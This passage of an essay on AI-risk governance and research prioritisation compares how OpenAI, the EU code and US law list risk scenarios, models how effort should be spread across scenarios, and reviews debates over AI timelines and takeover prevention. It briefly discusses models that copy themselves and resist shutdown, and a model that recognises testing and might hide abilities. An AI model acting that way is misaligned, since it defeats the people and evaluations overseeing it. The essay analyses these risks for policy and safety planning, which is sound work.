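Under all three rules, a scenario can qualify without a numerical probability. OpenAI requires a causal path, European companies can describe an event as "unlikely", and American agencies needed credible science. A federal appeals court made the American position explicit in 2006. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had argued that it could not quantify the chance of a terrorist attack on a store for spent nuclear fuel in California, and the court ruled that this did not excuse it from considering one. Another appeals court later declined to require such an analysis because it thought an attack would be too remote a consequence of the Commission's own decision.

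This is a reasonable way to list scenarios, because some precautions are worthwhile at lower probabilities than others. The difficulty is that the consequences of listing a scenario can discourage listing it. An American agency only has to write about a scenario it admits, while OpenAI may have to stop developing a model, so OpenAI has a much stronger reason to keep its list short. The European drafters combined a broad list with serious consequences, but they let each company judge how much analysis is enough.

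The three rules differ in how they treat a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown. OpenAI's framework lists this danger as a Research Category, so OpenAI studies it without setting the usual thresholds. The European code includes it under loss of control, and signatories must write scenarios for it. Under the 1986 wording, whether the scenario must be considered would depend on the evidence. Experiments in which models copied themselves would count for a lot, while a purely philosophical argument probably would not.

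### Slow harms and harms nobody can measure yet

A slow harm can meet OpenAI's fifth criterion if people can't repair it. For example, if officials hand a few more decisions to AI every year until no one can do the work without it, the change may well be irreversible. But OpenAI assesses one model or product at a time, and any single release might not cause a noticeable change. OpenAI argues that society has to deal with such problems. That is partly right, since no developer could solve this one alone, but it leaves open who will notice the problem in time.

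Thresholds for a single event have a similar gap. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators mentions risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A million frauds of $1,000 each would also cost $1 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. OpenAI could still count them, because its definition of systemic risk includes large single incidents but isn't limited to them.

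The European chapter leaves more room for slow harms. Speed and difficulty of reversal can make a risk more serious, but a risk can qualify without either. The chapter also lists risks to public mental health and the concentration of power as examples to look for, though neither is among the four risks that every company must assess.

In the United States, the Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations required federal agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including serious damage done over time by many small actions. An agency approving the tenth dam on a river therefore had to consider the effects of the other nine as well. The Council rescinded all of these regulations in 2025, but the National Environmental Policy Act still requires agencies to discuss long-term productivity and irreversible commitments of federal resources.

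For harms that nobody can measure, the American rule of 1986 was the most practical because it required the agency to state what it did not know and why that mattered. The European text invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and suggests extrapolating from current trends in AI. Yet it also requires measurable tiers of danger for each of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's public summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand, which is plausible for influence campaigns. But this approach means the company has published no level of persuasive ability at which it would hold a model back.

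The summary has tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory too. OpenAI's framework had left most of these dangers among the Research Categories, so legal duties seem to have led the company to publish thresholds sooner than it otherwise would have.

Even a danger that can be measured now may become impossible to measure later. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can do this might hide an ability, and a low score would then be weak evidence that the danger is low. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its 2025 framework, which calls for a test that overcomes the deception or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Such an estimate depends on judgement, much like the estimates for the harms that OpenAI left off its list because it could not measure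 them.

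## How much effort should an unlikely scenario get?

A list of scenarios, such as the one the European code requires, doesn't show how much time each of them deserves. Hanson had to think about this because readers kept telling him he had studied the wrong scenario. They expected ordinary AI to reach human level before brain emulations did, and some were indignant that he had spent a whole book on emulations.

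He replied in *Idea Talkers Clump* that, by his estimate, ordinary AI was getting at least 100 times as much attention as emulations, but was very unlikely to be 100 times as probable. He offered to bet on emulations at ten to one, paying $100 if other AI came first and collecting $1,000 if emulations did. He would profit on average only if emulations had more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of coming first. He blamed the imbalance on thinkers' preference for topics that others are already discussing, because having company makes them feel they chose well.

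His second argument was that work on a topic has diminishing returns, meaning each extra hour achieves less than the one before. An economist's first month on emulations might produce the conclusion about wages, while her twentieth might only refine the estimate of what emulations would spend on electricity. If returns didn't diminish and the stakes were equal, everyone should work only on the most likely scenario. Hanson inferred that effort should be spread more evenly across scenarios than probability is. Even if emulations were only 1% as likely as ordinary AI, he wrote, much more than 1% of thinkers should study them.

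### Sandberg's model

Anders Sandberg shared this intuition and tested it with a small model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. There are N scenarios, exactly one of which will happen, and scenario i has probability Pᵢ. A planner divides one unit of effort among them, giving aᵢ to scenario i. If scenario j happens, the payoff is √aⱼ, so doubling the payoff takes four times the effort. Work on the other scenarios turns out to be worth nothing. The expected payoff is:

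P₁√a₁ + P₂√a₂ + … + P_N√a_N

Suppose first that the planner knows the probabilities. At the best split, she can't gain by moving a little effort from one scenario to another, so the next hour must be equally valuable everywhere. A small addition to aᵢ raises the expected payoff at the rate Pᵢ / (2√aᵢ). Setting this equal to the same constant for every scenario makes √aᵢ proportional to Pᵢ, and therefore:

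aᵢ ∝ Pᵢ²

The effort a scenario gets should be proportional to the square of its probability. If two scenarios have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the likelier one should get 16 times as much effort, or about 94% of the total. This split is less even than the probabilities, which is the opposite of what Hanson and Sandberg expected.

If the payoff is the logarithm of effort instead, every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The next hour is then worth Pᵢ / aᵢ, and making this equal across scenarios gives:

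aᵢ ∝ Pᵢ

The 80% scenario now gets 80% of the effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reminded Hanson of this result, and Hanson added a note to his post withdrawing the claim that effort should be spread more evenly across scenarios than probability is.

He may have given it up too readily. Some topics run out, so that no amount of further work would add much, and returns then diminish even faster than a logarithm. One simple curve of this kind has a payoff equal to some ceiling minus 1/a. The same derivation makes the best effort proportional to the square root of probability:

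| Payoff from effort a | Value of the next hour after effort doubles | Best split | Split if one scenario is ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| √a | 71% of before | Square of probability | 100 to 1 |
| log a | 50% | Probability | 10 to 1 |
| Ceiling − 1/a | 25% | Square root of probability | About 3 to 1 |

On the last curve, a scenario that is 1% as likely as another should get 10% as much effort, as Hanson originally claimed. He also reported that returns fell sharply while he was writing his book. That is one author's impression of one project, but it fits the bottom row at least as well as the top row.

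### Which curve is realistic?

Nobody has measured the returns to studying scenarios, so the best evidence comes from research in general. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in any area with many different problems. One sign is that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew a similar conclusion in 1978 from the steady rate of first-rate scientific discoveries.

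To see the theory behind the claim, suppose a field has ten problems that take a day each, ten that take ten days and ten that take a hundred. If researchers start with the easy ones, the first ten take 10 days in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. When the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, each tenfold increase in effort yields roughly the same benefit, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result when researchers know which problems offer the best value and, with some distortion, when they know nothing and work on every problem at once.

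The pattern breaks down if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. It can also fail early in a field, when returns may be better than logarithmic, and late, when they may be worse. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found roughly square-root returns in new fields and logarithmic returns in mature ones. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors as a share of all contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. Still, his result suggests that planners shouldn't assume a neglected scenario and a crowded one are on the same part of the curve.

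### When the probabilities are guesses

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the true probabilities, but nobody studying the future does. Sandberg therefore simulated the square-root model for planners with different amounts of knowledge about the probabilities. He made effort proportional to probability raised to a power α. If α is 0, every scenario gets the same effort. If α is 1, effort is proportional to probability, and higher values concentrate effort on the most likely scenarios.

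With two scenarios and known probabilities, an even split of effort yielded about 0.71 on average, and the best rule yielded about 0.8. When Sandberg replaced the planner's estimates with random numbers, an even split was best, because favouring a scenario for no reason wastes effort.

The case of two scenarios is simple enough to solve exactly. If the true probability of the first scenario is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average payoffs are:

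| How the planner divides effort | Probabilities known | Estimates are pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| In proportion to probability | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| By the square of probability | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Everything on the likelier scenario | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The square rule is best for a planner who knows the probabilities, but it does only 0.01 better than the proportional rule, and it does 0.05 worse if her estimates are worthless. A planner who doubts her estimates can therefore divide effort in proportion to them and give up very little, even if returns follow a square root.

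Putting all effort into the likeliest scenario looks tolerable in the middle column only because there are two scenarios. With 100 scenarios, and probabilities that Sandberg drew at random, it yields about 0.05, since even the likeliest scenario typically has only about a 5% chance. The even split yields 0.10 and the square rule about 0.14.

Most planners know something, so Sandberg also tried estimates that blend the truth with noise. If β is the share of truth in the blend, he found that the best power was roughly:

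α ≈ 4β

With a blend that is half truth and half noise, this gives a power of 2, which is exactly right. The true and random numbers come from the same distribution, so the planner's best guess at the true probability is the blend itself, and she should square it as before. But the rule can't hold all the way to full knowledge, because at β = 1 it gives a power of 4, and the best power there is 2, as derived above. The error would make little difference, since with two scenarios the fourth power still yields about 0.80. Still, the formula is not a reason to concentrate more and more heavily as the planner's knowledge improves.

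Sandberg concluded that Hanson was right after all, and that people should explore as many scenarios as is feasible. He reasoned that there are very many possible scenarios and that further effort improves forecasts only slowly. This conclusion relies on the results for planners who know little. Planners could plausibly know that little about a list of 100 possible societies in 2200, but people who compare emulations with ordinary AI have quite a lot of evidence about which will come first.

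### Is the next hour better spent on emulations?

If Hanson's figures are right, ordinary AI is ten times more likely than emulations and gets 100 times the effort. With square-root returns, the next hour on ordinary AI is √100 = 10 times less productive than one on emulations, but ten times more likely to matter. An hour on either scenario is therefore equally valuable, and the existing division of effort is ideal. With logarithmic returns, the next hour on ordinary AI is 100 times less productive, so even after accounting for probability, an hour on emulations is worth ten times as much.

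Hanson's odds were generous to emulations. If they have only the 1% chance that forecasters on Metaculus gave them, other AI is roughly 100 times likelier to come first:

| Chance that emulation comes first | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (other AI ten times likelier) | Equal value | An hour on emulations is worth 10 times as much |
| 1% (other AI roughly 100 times likelier) | An hour on other AI is worth about 10 times as much | About equal value |

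A funder who trusts Hanson and the forecasters equally could average their estimates, which gives emulations a probability of about 5%. The ideal ratio of effort is then about 360 to 1 with square-root returns and 19 to 1 with logarithmic returns. Hanson's ratio of 100 to 1 lies between them, so the funder should move money away from emulations if returns are square-root and towards them if returns are logarithmic.

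Wagner-Döbler's result helps Hanson's case, because the comparison depends on how quickly returns fall between the small amount of effort that emulations get and the large amount that ordinary AI gets. Even if both topics begin with square-root returns, ordinary AI may have reached the logarithmic stage long ago. If its returns turned logarithmic at about the level of effort that emulations now get, the logarithmic column applies. Even then, using the forecasters' odds, an hour of work on emulations would be worth only about as much as an hour on other AI, and less if Hanson overestimated the imbalance in attention.

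The imbalance has probably grown since he wrote, because many more people now study advanced AI. That strengthens his argument for a small amount of work on emulations. But progress in AI has also made it harder to believe that emulations will come first.

### Stakes

Sandberg's model treats every scenario as equally important. To account for differences in importance, the planner should replace Pᵢ with Pᵢ × Sᵢ in each formula, where Sᵢ is how much an analysis of scenario i could achieve if that scenario occurred. A scenario that is one tenth as likely as another but ten times as important deserves equal effort. With square-root returns, a planner who overestimates S threefold for one scenario will give it about nine times too much effort relative to the others.

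Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that effort should be roughly proportional to probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He would start with probability alone and adjust only after some work on each scenario, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is, or how much anyone could influence it, until they have explored it. This is sensible when analysts know nothing about the scenarios yet, but less convincing when the stakes are fairly obvious from the start, as in a scenario where everyone dies.

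He thought at the time that AI risk got far too much attention from people who think seriously about the future, but he also thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who keeps his rule but updates that estimate would now give AI a much larger share of that attention.

Hanson has also objected to other people's scenarios as unlikely. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that only "a small minority" should explore a future in which one team suddenly invents human-level AI. But such a future could be disastrous and leave no time to react, so the effort it gets should depend on its probability multiplied by its stakes.

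A neglected topic can also be a poor investment. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, notes that a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times the world's annual spending on emulation, which would naively buy a decade or more of progress. Yet the memo concludes that spending like this before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective. Almost all the benefit would come from a future in which emulations greatly reduce the danger from AI and a global moratorium delays AI long enough to develop them. Both conditions seem unlikely. The estimate is very rough, and it applies to building emulations, which costs vastly more than thinking about them.

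### Findings that serve several scenarios

The model also assumes that work on one scenario is worthless in all the others. Hanson disagrees. He says his analysis would remain fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income because other AI earned much of the rest. That is a reason to give the scenario more effort than its own probability would justify.

Work on ordinary AI can also apply to emulations, which weakens Hanson's case. Suppose emulations have had one unit of effort and ordinary AI has had 100, but a tenth of the work on ordinary AI applies equally well to a world of emulations. That tenth might include studies of how to tax software workers or support people who lose their jobs. The emulation scenario then benefits from 11 units of work, so the imbalance is about 9 to 1 rather than 100 to 1.

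With Hanson's ten-to-one odds and square-root returns, an hour spent on work that applies only to ordinary AI is now worth 3.3 times as much as an hour on work that applies only to emulations. With logarithmic returns, the two are about equal. An hour on a question that matters equally in both scenarios is worth more than either, because it counts towards both. An analyst who wants to study emulations should choose questions that research on ordinary AI is unlikely to answer, such as who may copy a scan of a dead person's brain.

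### Projects that are too small to be useful

On all three curves, the first hour spent on an unstudied scenario is worth more than any later hour. Taken literally, this means every conceivable scenario deserves at least a few minutes. But an analyst may need weeks of reading before she can add anything. Hanson accepted that a topic sometimes needs a critical mass of researchers, but saw little evidence that emulation scenarios did.

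A minimum useful amount of effort matters most when there are many scenarios. A team might have no idea which of 100 scenarios will happen, and have enough time to study only 25 properly. If it divides its effort equally among those 25 and one of them happens, the payoff is √(1/25), or 0.2. The chance of that is 25%, so the expected payoff is 0.05. An even split across all 100 would yield 0.1 if small projects were useful, but they aren't, so it would yield nothing. The team is therefore right to choose 25 and drop the rest.

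Building an emulation takes a much larger minimum effort than writing about one. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning a human brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and half a scan would probably not produce half an emulation. Hanson's book took one economist several years, and a legal study might take one lawyer a few weeks. The case for spreading effort widely is therefore much stronger for analysis than for engineering.

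### Paying for better probabilities first

A planner who doesn't know the probabilities could spend part of the budget on estimating them and divide the rest based on those estimates. Sandberg added this to the model by assuming estimates improve with the square root of the effort spent on them. He found the strategy surprisingly inefficient, because better estimates raise the payoff only modestly and time spent on them leaves less for studying the scenarios.

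With two scenarios, learning their probabilities exactly is worth at most about a quarter of a planner's budget. This knowledge raises the average payoff from 0.71 to 0.81. If she spends a share γ of her budget to get it, the payoff from what remains is 0.81 × √(1 − γ), which falls below 0.71 once γ exceeds about 24%. With 100 scenarios the limit rises to about half, because knowing where to concentrate gains her more.

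Real forecasts are far from perfect, so they are worth much less than these limits. Sandberg suggests spending a modest amount on forecasting when good estimates are easy to get, and working directly on the scenarios when good estimates are very hard to get. For emulations, a funder can look up the existing forecasts in an afternoon. Knowing whether the right figure is 1% or 9% would change the best split considerably, but a large forecasting project might not narrow that range, and the same money would pay for many weeks of work on the scenario.

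## Should scenarios in which advanced AI comes soon get extra weight?

People who work on AI risk face the same trade-off between probability and stakes in deciding which arrival date to plan for. An hour's work may do far more good if transformative AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045, so an early date could deserve most of the effort even if it is fairly unlikely. Kokotajlo raised the question in 2020, in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* One argument there for early dates was that some people worried about safety already worked on the projects that would build the technology if it came soon. If it took longer, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it instead.

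### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should plan around a single date. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, is very unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he also gives about a 10% chance to dates well after 2050. Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Preparing only for the most likely term would mean planning for a scenario with about a one-in-three chance.

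If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies and technologies as today, and probably the same president. By 2035, China may have built a strong chip industry in response to American export controls, a bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may be above 10%. The public may have stopped listening to researchers who warned of imminent catastrophe. Plans that depend on the details of today's world therefore become less useful the longer AI takes. Laws that no parliament would pass now may also become possible.

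Ord also thinks people give up too easily on slow projects. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This is slightly too high, because some of the book's good would come after the fifth year, when AI is more likely to have arrived. Ord puts the chance that AI has not arrived by 2038 at 50%, so a book that did its good evenly between 2031 and 2038 would keep about 65%. It would still be worth writing if it would do twice as much good as the best quick project if transformative AI didn't arrive first.

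Ord wants governments and universities to work on scenarios in which advanced AI comes soon more than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this, and may even be betting on an early date. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* disputed this, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and thought too few people were trying to slow AI down.

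### Greenblatt's case for the early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has also written plans for different levels of political will, replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines. He accepted that the distribution should be wide, but gave four reasons why work aimed at its early part has more leverage:

- Few people are working on the problem now, so each of them contributes more.
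- Less will have changed by the time AI arrives, which makes it easier to choose the right target.
- Early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater.
- People think more concretely about the near future, and he expects this to reduce some of their biases.

He also considers early dates quite likely, giving a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Ord's 20% for the next five years is for a later milestone, AI transforming the world, which might come some time after a company automates its research, but the two men clearly disagree. Ord thinks that disagreement among well-informed people should make everyone less confident. Greenblatt replies that deferring to other experts would make his median somewhat later, but would also raise the probability he gives to very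 early dates.

The disagreement about dates matters less than it seems. A five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's odds and 50% on Greenblatt's, so it has to be 1.25 times or twice as good as a project that has immediate results. Now suppose that work done today does three times as much good as the same work in five years, because the problem is so neglected. The five-year project then has to be 3.75 times as good on Ord's odds and six times as good on Greenblatt's. This extra value of early work triples how good the project has to be, while switching from Ord's odds to Greenblatt's multiplies it by only 1.6.

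Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. A good test for deception in today's models might well help in 2035 if models still work in a similar way. But some work aimed at short timelines does harm if AI takes longer. A company that believes the technology is two years away may build more capable models to have a say over safety. If its estimate is wrong, it will have sped up the race and left everyone with less time.

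Long-term research may also be more useful on short timelines than Greenblatt suggests. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to a capable AI, which would otherwise have to rely more on its own judgement about what to study. This only works if the AI is trustworthy enough to do the research and its owners choose to devote computing power to that research.

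In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord agreed with Greenblatt that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He said that a person who spends four years on something that AI then makes obsolete may feel foolish but could still have made the right decision.

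Ord compared the problem to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Ord wants somebody to prepare for each plausible date, but doesn't think any one person has to prepare for all of them. Most people could still work on early dates. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about how many should, but neither has given a percentage, so the practical difference may be small.

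### Is the future worth more if AI comes later?

Forethought's Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor think this debate overlooks how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover does more good if that future is better, which may depend on when AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note, compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

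In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies almost certainly builds transformative AI, and the world has hardly adapted to the technology. Progress then speeds up very suddenly. In the 2035 scenario, AI at today's level or better has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers have had nearly twenty more years to learn than in the 2027 scenario, and the final acceleration is probably slower.

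Let P be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if people avoid it. Taking a future under AI takeover as worth nothing, the expected value is P × V, and there are two ways to increase it:

- Takeover impact: raising P by ΔP gains ΔP × V.
- Trajectory impact: raising V by ΔV gains P × ΔV.

An engineer who finds a way to detect deceptive models has takeover impact, while a lawyer who makes it harder for a president to use AI to stage a coup has trajectory impact.

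To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible one. They list four conditions for reaching such an outcome, and each estimated the probability of every condition, given no takeover and that the conditions above it hold. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell:

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
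| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can make deals with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **V** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

V is the product of the four probabilities. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

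Both authors rank 2035 first. If AI comes very soon, progress may be so sudden that a few people can seize power before institutions react. If it comes late, China is more likely to gain a decisive advantage, and both authors put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if it does. They put the risk under an American lead much lower, between 7% and 22% depending on the date.

The first row, however, explains little of the difference between 2027 and 2035. If we give 2027 the same probabilities as 2035 in the two rows about values and reflection, Taylor's V for 2027 rises to 0.26, against 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's rises to 0.064, against 0.068. Concentration of power also affects those rows, since a hundred rulers are less likely than a million voters to include people with good values. But Taylor calls her figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he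 is particularly unsure about the last one.

Forethought strongly caveats the ranking. Before doing the calculation, MacAskill and Taylor thought the future would probably be worth more if AI came later, because a world with very short timelines seemed chaotic. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include V.

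### Advice for different kinds of work

V is about 1.3 times as high for 2035 as for 2027 on Taylor's figures, and about 1.5 times as high on MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can do this, because skilled people would be the scarcest resource if AI came soon. They advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new projects have to find and train staff. With more time, a funder can build up organisations gradually. If the final acceleration is slow, the funder may also be able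 to pay for many AI workers about as capable as people.

A funder's resources may also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six, which would do about 1.5 to 2.4 times as much good with the square-root returns in Sandberg's model. But governments and other donors would probably be spending much more by then too, which might leave less for the funder to do.

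These comparisons deliberately leave out how likely each scenario is. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds of 1.3 and 1.5 double to about 2.6 and 3. The end of 2027 is also little more than a year away, so a researcher who starts a project today has little time to affect that scenario. The reasoning could still apply to 2028 or 2029.

For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for advanced AI to arrive around 2045. They calculate the impact of such work by multiplying the probability of avoiding takeover by how much the work would improve the future if takeover is avoided. They expect that probability to be higher on longer timelines because there will have been more safety research and AI progress will probably be slower. One argument against this is that today's models learn from human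 writing, which may make them easier to align than later models.

They don't know whether ΔV would be higher or lower. Twenty years of thought might reveal much better ways to improve the future. But people in AI safety now have close links with the leading companies, and they might have little access to a project run by the American or Chinese government. The advice therefore rests mainly on the difference in P, which could be small. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one. The later scenario is better by a factor of only 1.3, and losing a quarter of one's influence would cancel that advantage. If the chances are 30% and 60%, the factor is two, so the advice is more persuasive to people who are pessimistic about takeover.

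V also affects which kind of work to choose. If P is 80% and V is 0.05, close to MacAskill's estimates, raising V by 0.01 gains 16 times as much as raising P by one percentage point. If V is 0.25, closer to Taylor's estimate, it gains about three times as much. But raising V by 0.01 may be far harder than raising P by one point. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go into improving the future, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He was inclined to reject both claims but was very uncertain.

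### When will people make the important decisions?

Ord treats the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline for work to have its effect. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), published on Multiplier, the blog of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tlevin argues that the most important decisions will be spread over many years, some before and some after any milestone. The post proposes estimating the share of important decisions in each period, then multiplying each share by leverage.

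The shares come from Greenblatt, who endorsed them in conversation. For leverage, tlevin uses 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after that. The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by this total gives the adjusted share. The last column repeats the calculation with milder multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 1/1.5:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share | Share with milder leverage |
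|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 28% |

The years before 2029 deserve by far the most weight under the original multipliers but rank third under the milder ones, which move the period after 2036 from last to first.

The evidence for the original multipliers is thin. tlevin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong. The multipliers also don't match the shares used in the calculation, because they describe worlds in which advanced AI arrives by a certain date, while the shares describe decisions people make by that date. An important decision in 2028 could belong to a world in which AI arrives in 2040, and it isn't clear that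 the decision should get the multiplier of 3.

The post gives the example of someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until 2036, and make no difference after that. If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options are equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect achieves as much as seven years without the degree.

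Suppose instead that her work in each period counts in proportion to the decisions made then. Without the degree she scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and with it 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better. If m is the leverage of work before 2029, skipping the degree is better when:

15m + 45 > 63

This is true whenever m is above 1.2, so she should skip the degree whether m is 3 or 1.5, even though those values give very different distributions. If the degree made her 60% more effective, the right-hand side would be 72 and the threshold 1.8, so she should skip it if m is 3 and take it if m is 1.5.

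The degree would at least remain useful if AI took longer than expected. tlevin thinks research aimed at long timelines is harder to justify, because many more people will probably work on the problem later and anyone who starts now has to guess what the technology and politics will be like.

### How dangerous is each scenario?

Oscar Delaney lists arguments on both sides in *What timelines to act on*. One reason to start with short timelines is that people can change their plans if advanced AI takes longer, but can't go back and prepare if it comes sooner. This doesn't apply to work that has to happen in sequence over many years, such as building a movement or negotiating some kinds of treaty. One reason to focus on longer timelines is that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and would have more influence later. Another is that a future American government may be more willing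 to regulate AI than the Trump administration.

Delaney's list also includes two arguments that depend on the overall level of danger. An optimist may think a catastrophe is likely only if AI comes unusually soon, and so focus on that case. A pessimist may instead focus on AI coming late, because they think people have little chance of success otherwise.

A simple model gives both of them what they want. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of success along an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. The gain from a little more effort is then proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. With invented figures:

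| | P if AI comes soon | P if AI comes late | Where effort gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 95% | Soon, by 3.4 times |
| Pessimist | 5% | 20% | Late, by 3.4 times |

The optimist and the pessimist agree that advanced AI is more dangerous if it comes soon, but they should work on opposite scenarios. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument about danger depends on his estimate of the risk.

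Delaney finds the arguments for short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests focusing on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 for Kokotajlo and between 2031 and 2038 for Ord, so even people who accept Delaney's rule could plan for quite different years. Delaney also thinks that people with the same beliefs about timelines should specialise according to their position, with someone who already works at a leading AI company concentrating on very short timelines and someone still at school on longer ones.

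### Disagreements about facts and about values

Most of these disputes are about facts, such as when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and whether safety researchers will still have influence in 2045. We will eventually learn some of these facts, but claims about leverage will be harder to check, because advanced AI will arrive only once and nobody will see how much the same work would have achieved if it had arrived at a different time.

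The estimates of V also depend on values. MacAskill and Taylor count a future as a success only if it is close to the best possible one. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and stay in control of its future might use only the second row of their table, where the probabilities are nearly the same for all three dates. The 2035 scenario would then lose its advantage in V, and a funder could simply ask where its money would most reduce takeover risk.

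Another moral disagreement looks like a factual one. For 2027, Taylor gives a 57% chance that enough people will have good enough values, while MacAskill gives 16%. One of his reasons is that he puts some weight on the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, would qualify. Better forecasting can't settle whether that is the right standard. The disagreement makes little difference to the choice between 2027 and 2035, because both estimates rise by a similar proportion between the two dates. It matters much more to the choice between preventing a takeover and improving the future that would follow without one.

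## How have conditional analyses changed research, funding and policy?

Most evidence that conditional analyses have changed research, funding or policy is testimony from authors, who often report that writing a scenario changed their own priorities. Other people usually cannot check these reports. Evidence is stronger when a company or funder gives a scenario as its reason for doing something that takes substantial money or effort, but there is only a little of this. The best evidence would be a change that outsiders can see and that probably would not have happened without the scenario, and there is hardly any.

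### Plans for different levels of political will

How to prepare for advanced AI that comes soon depends partly on how hard companies and governments are trying to make it safe. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five levels of effort and the safety work that each would allow:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, which cooperate closely | About 10 years |
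| B | The American government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which uses up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

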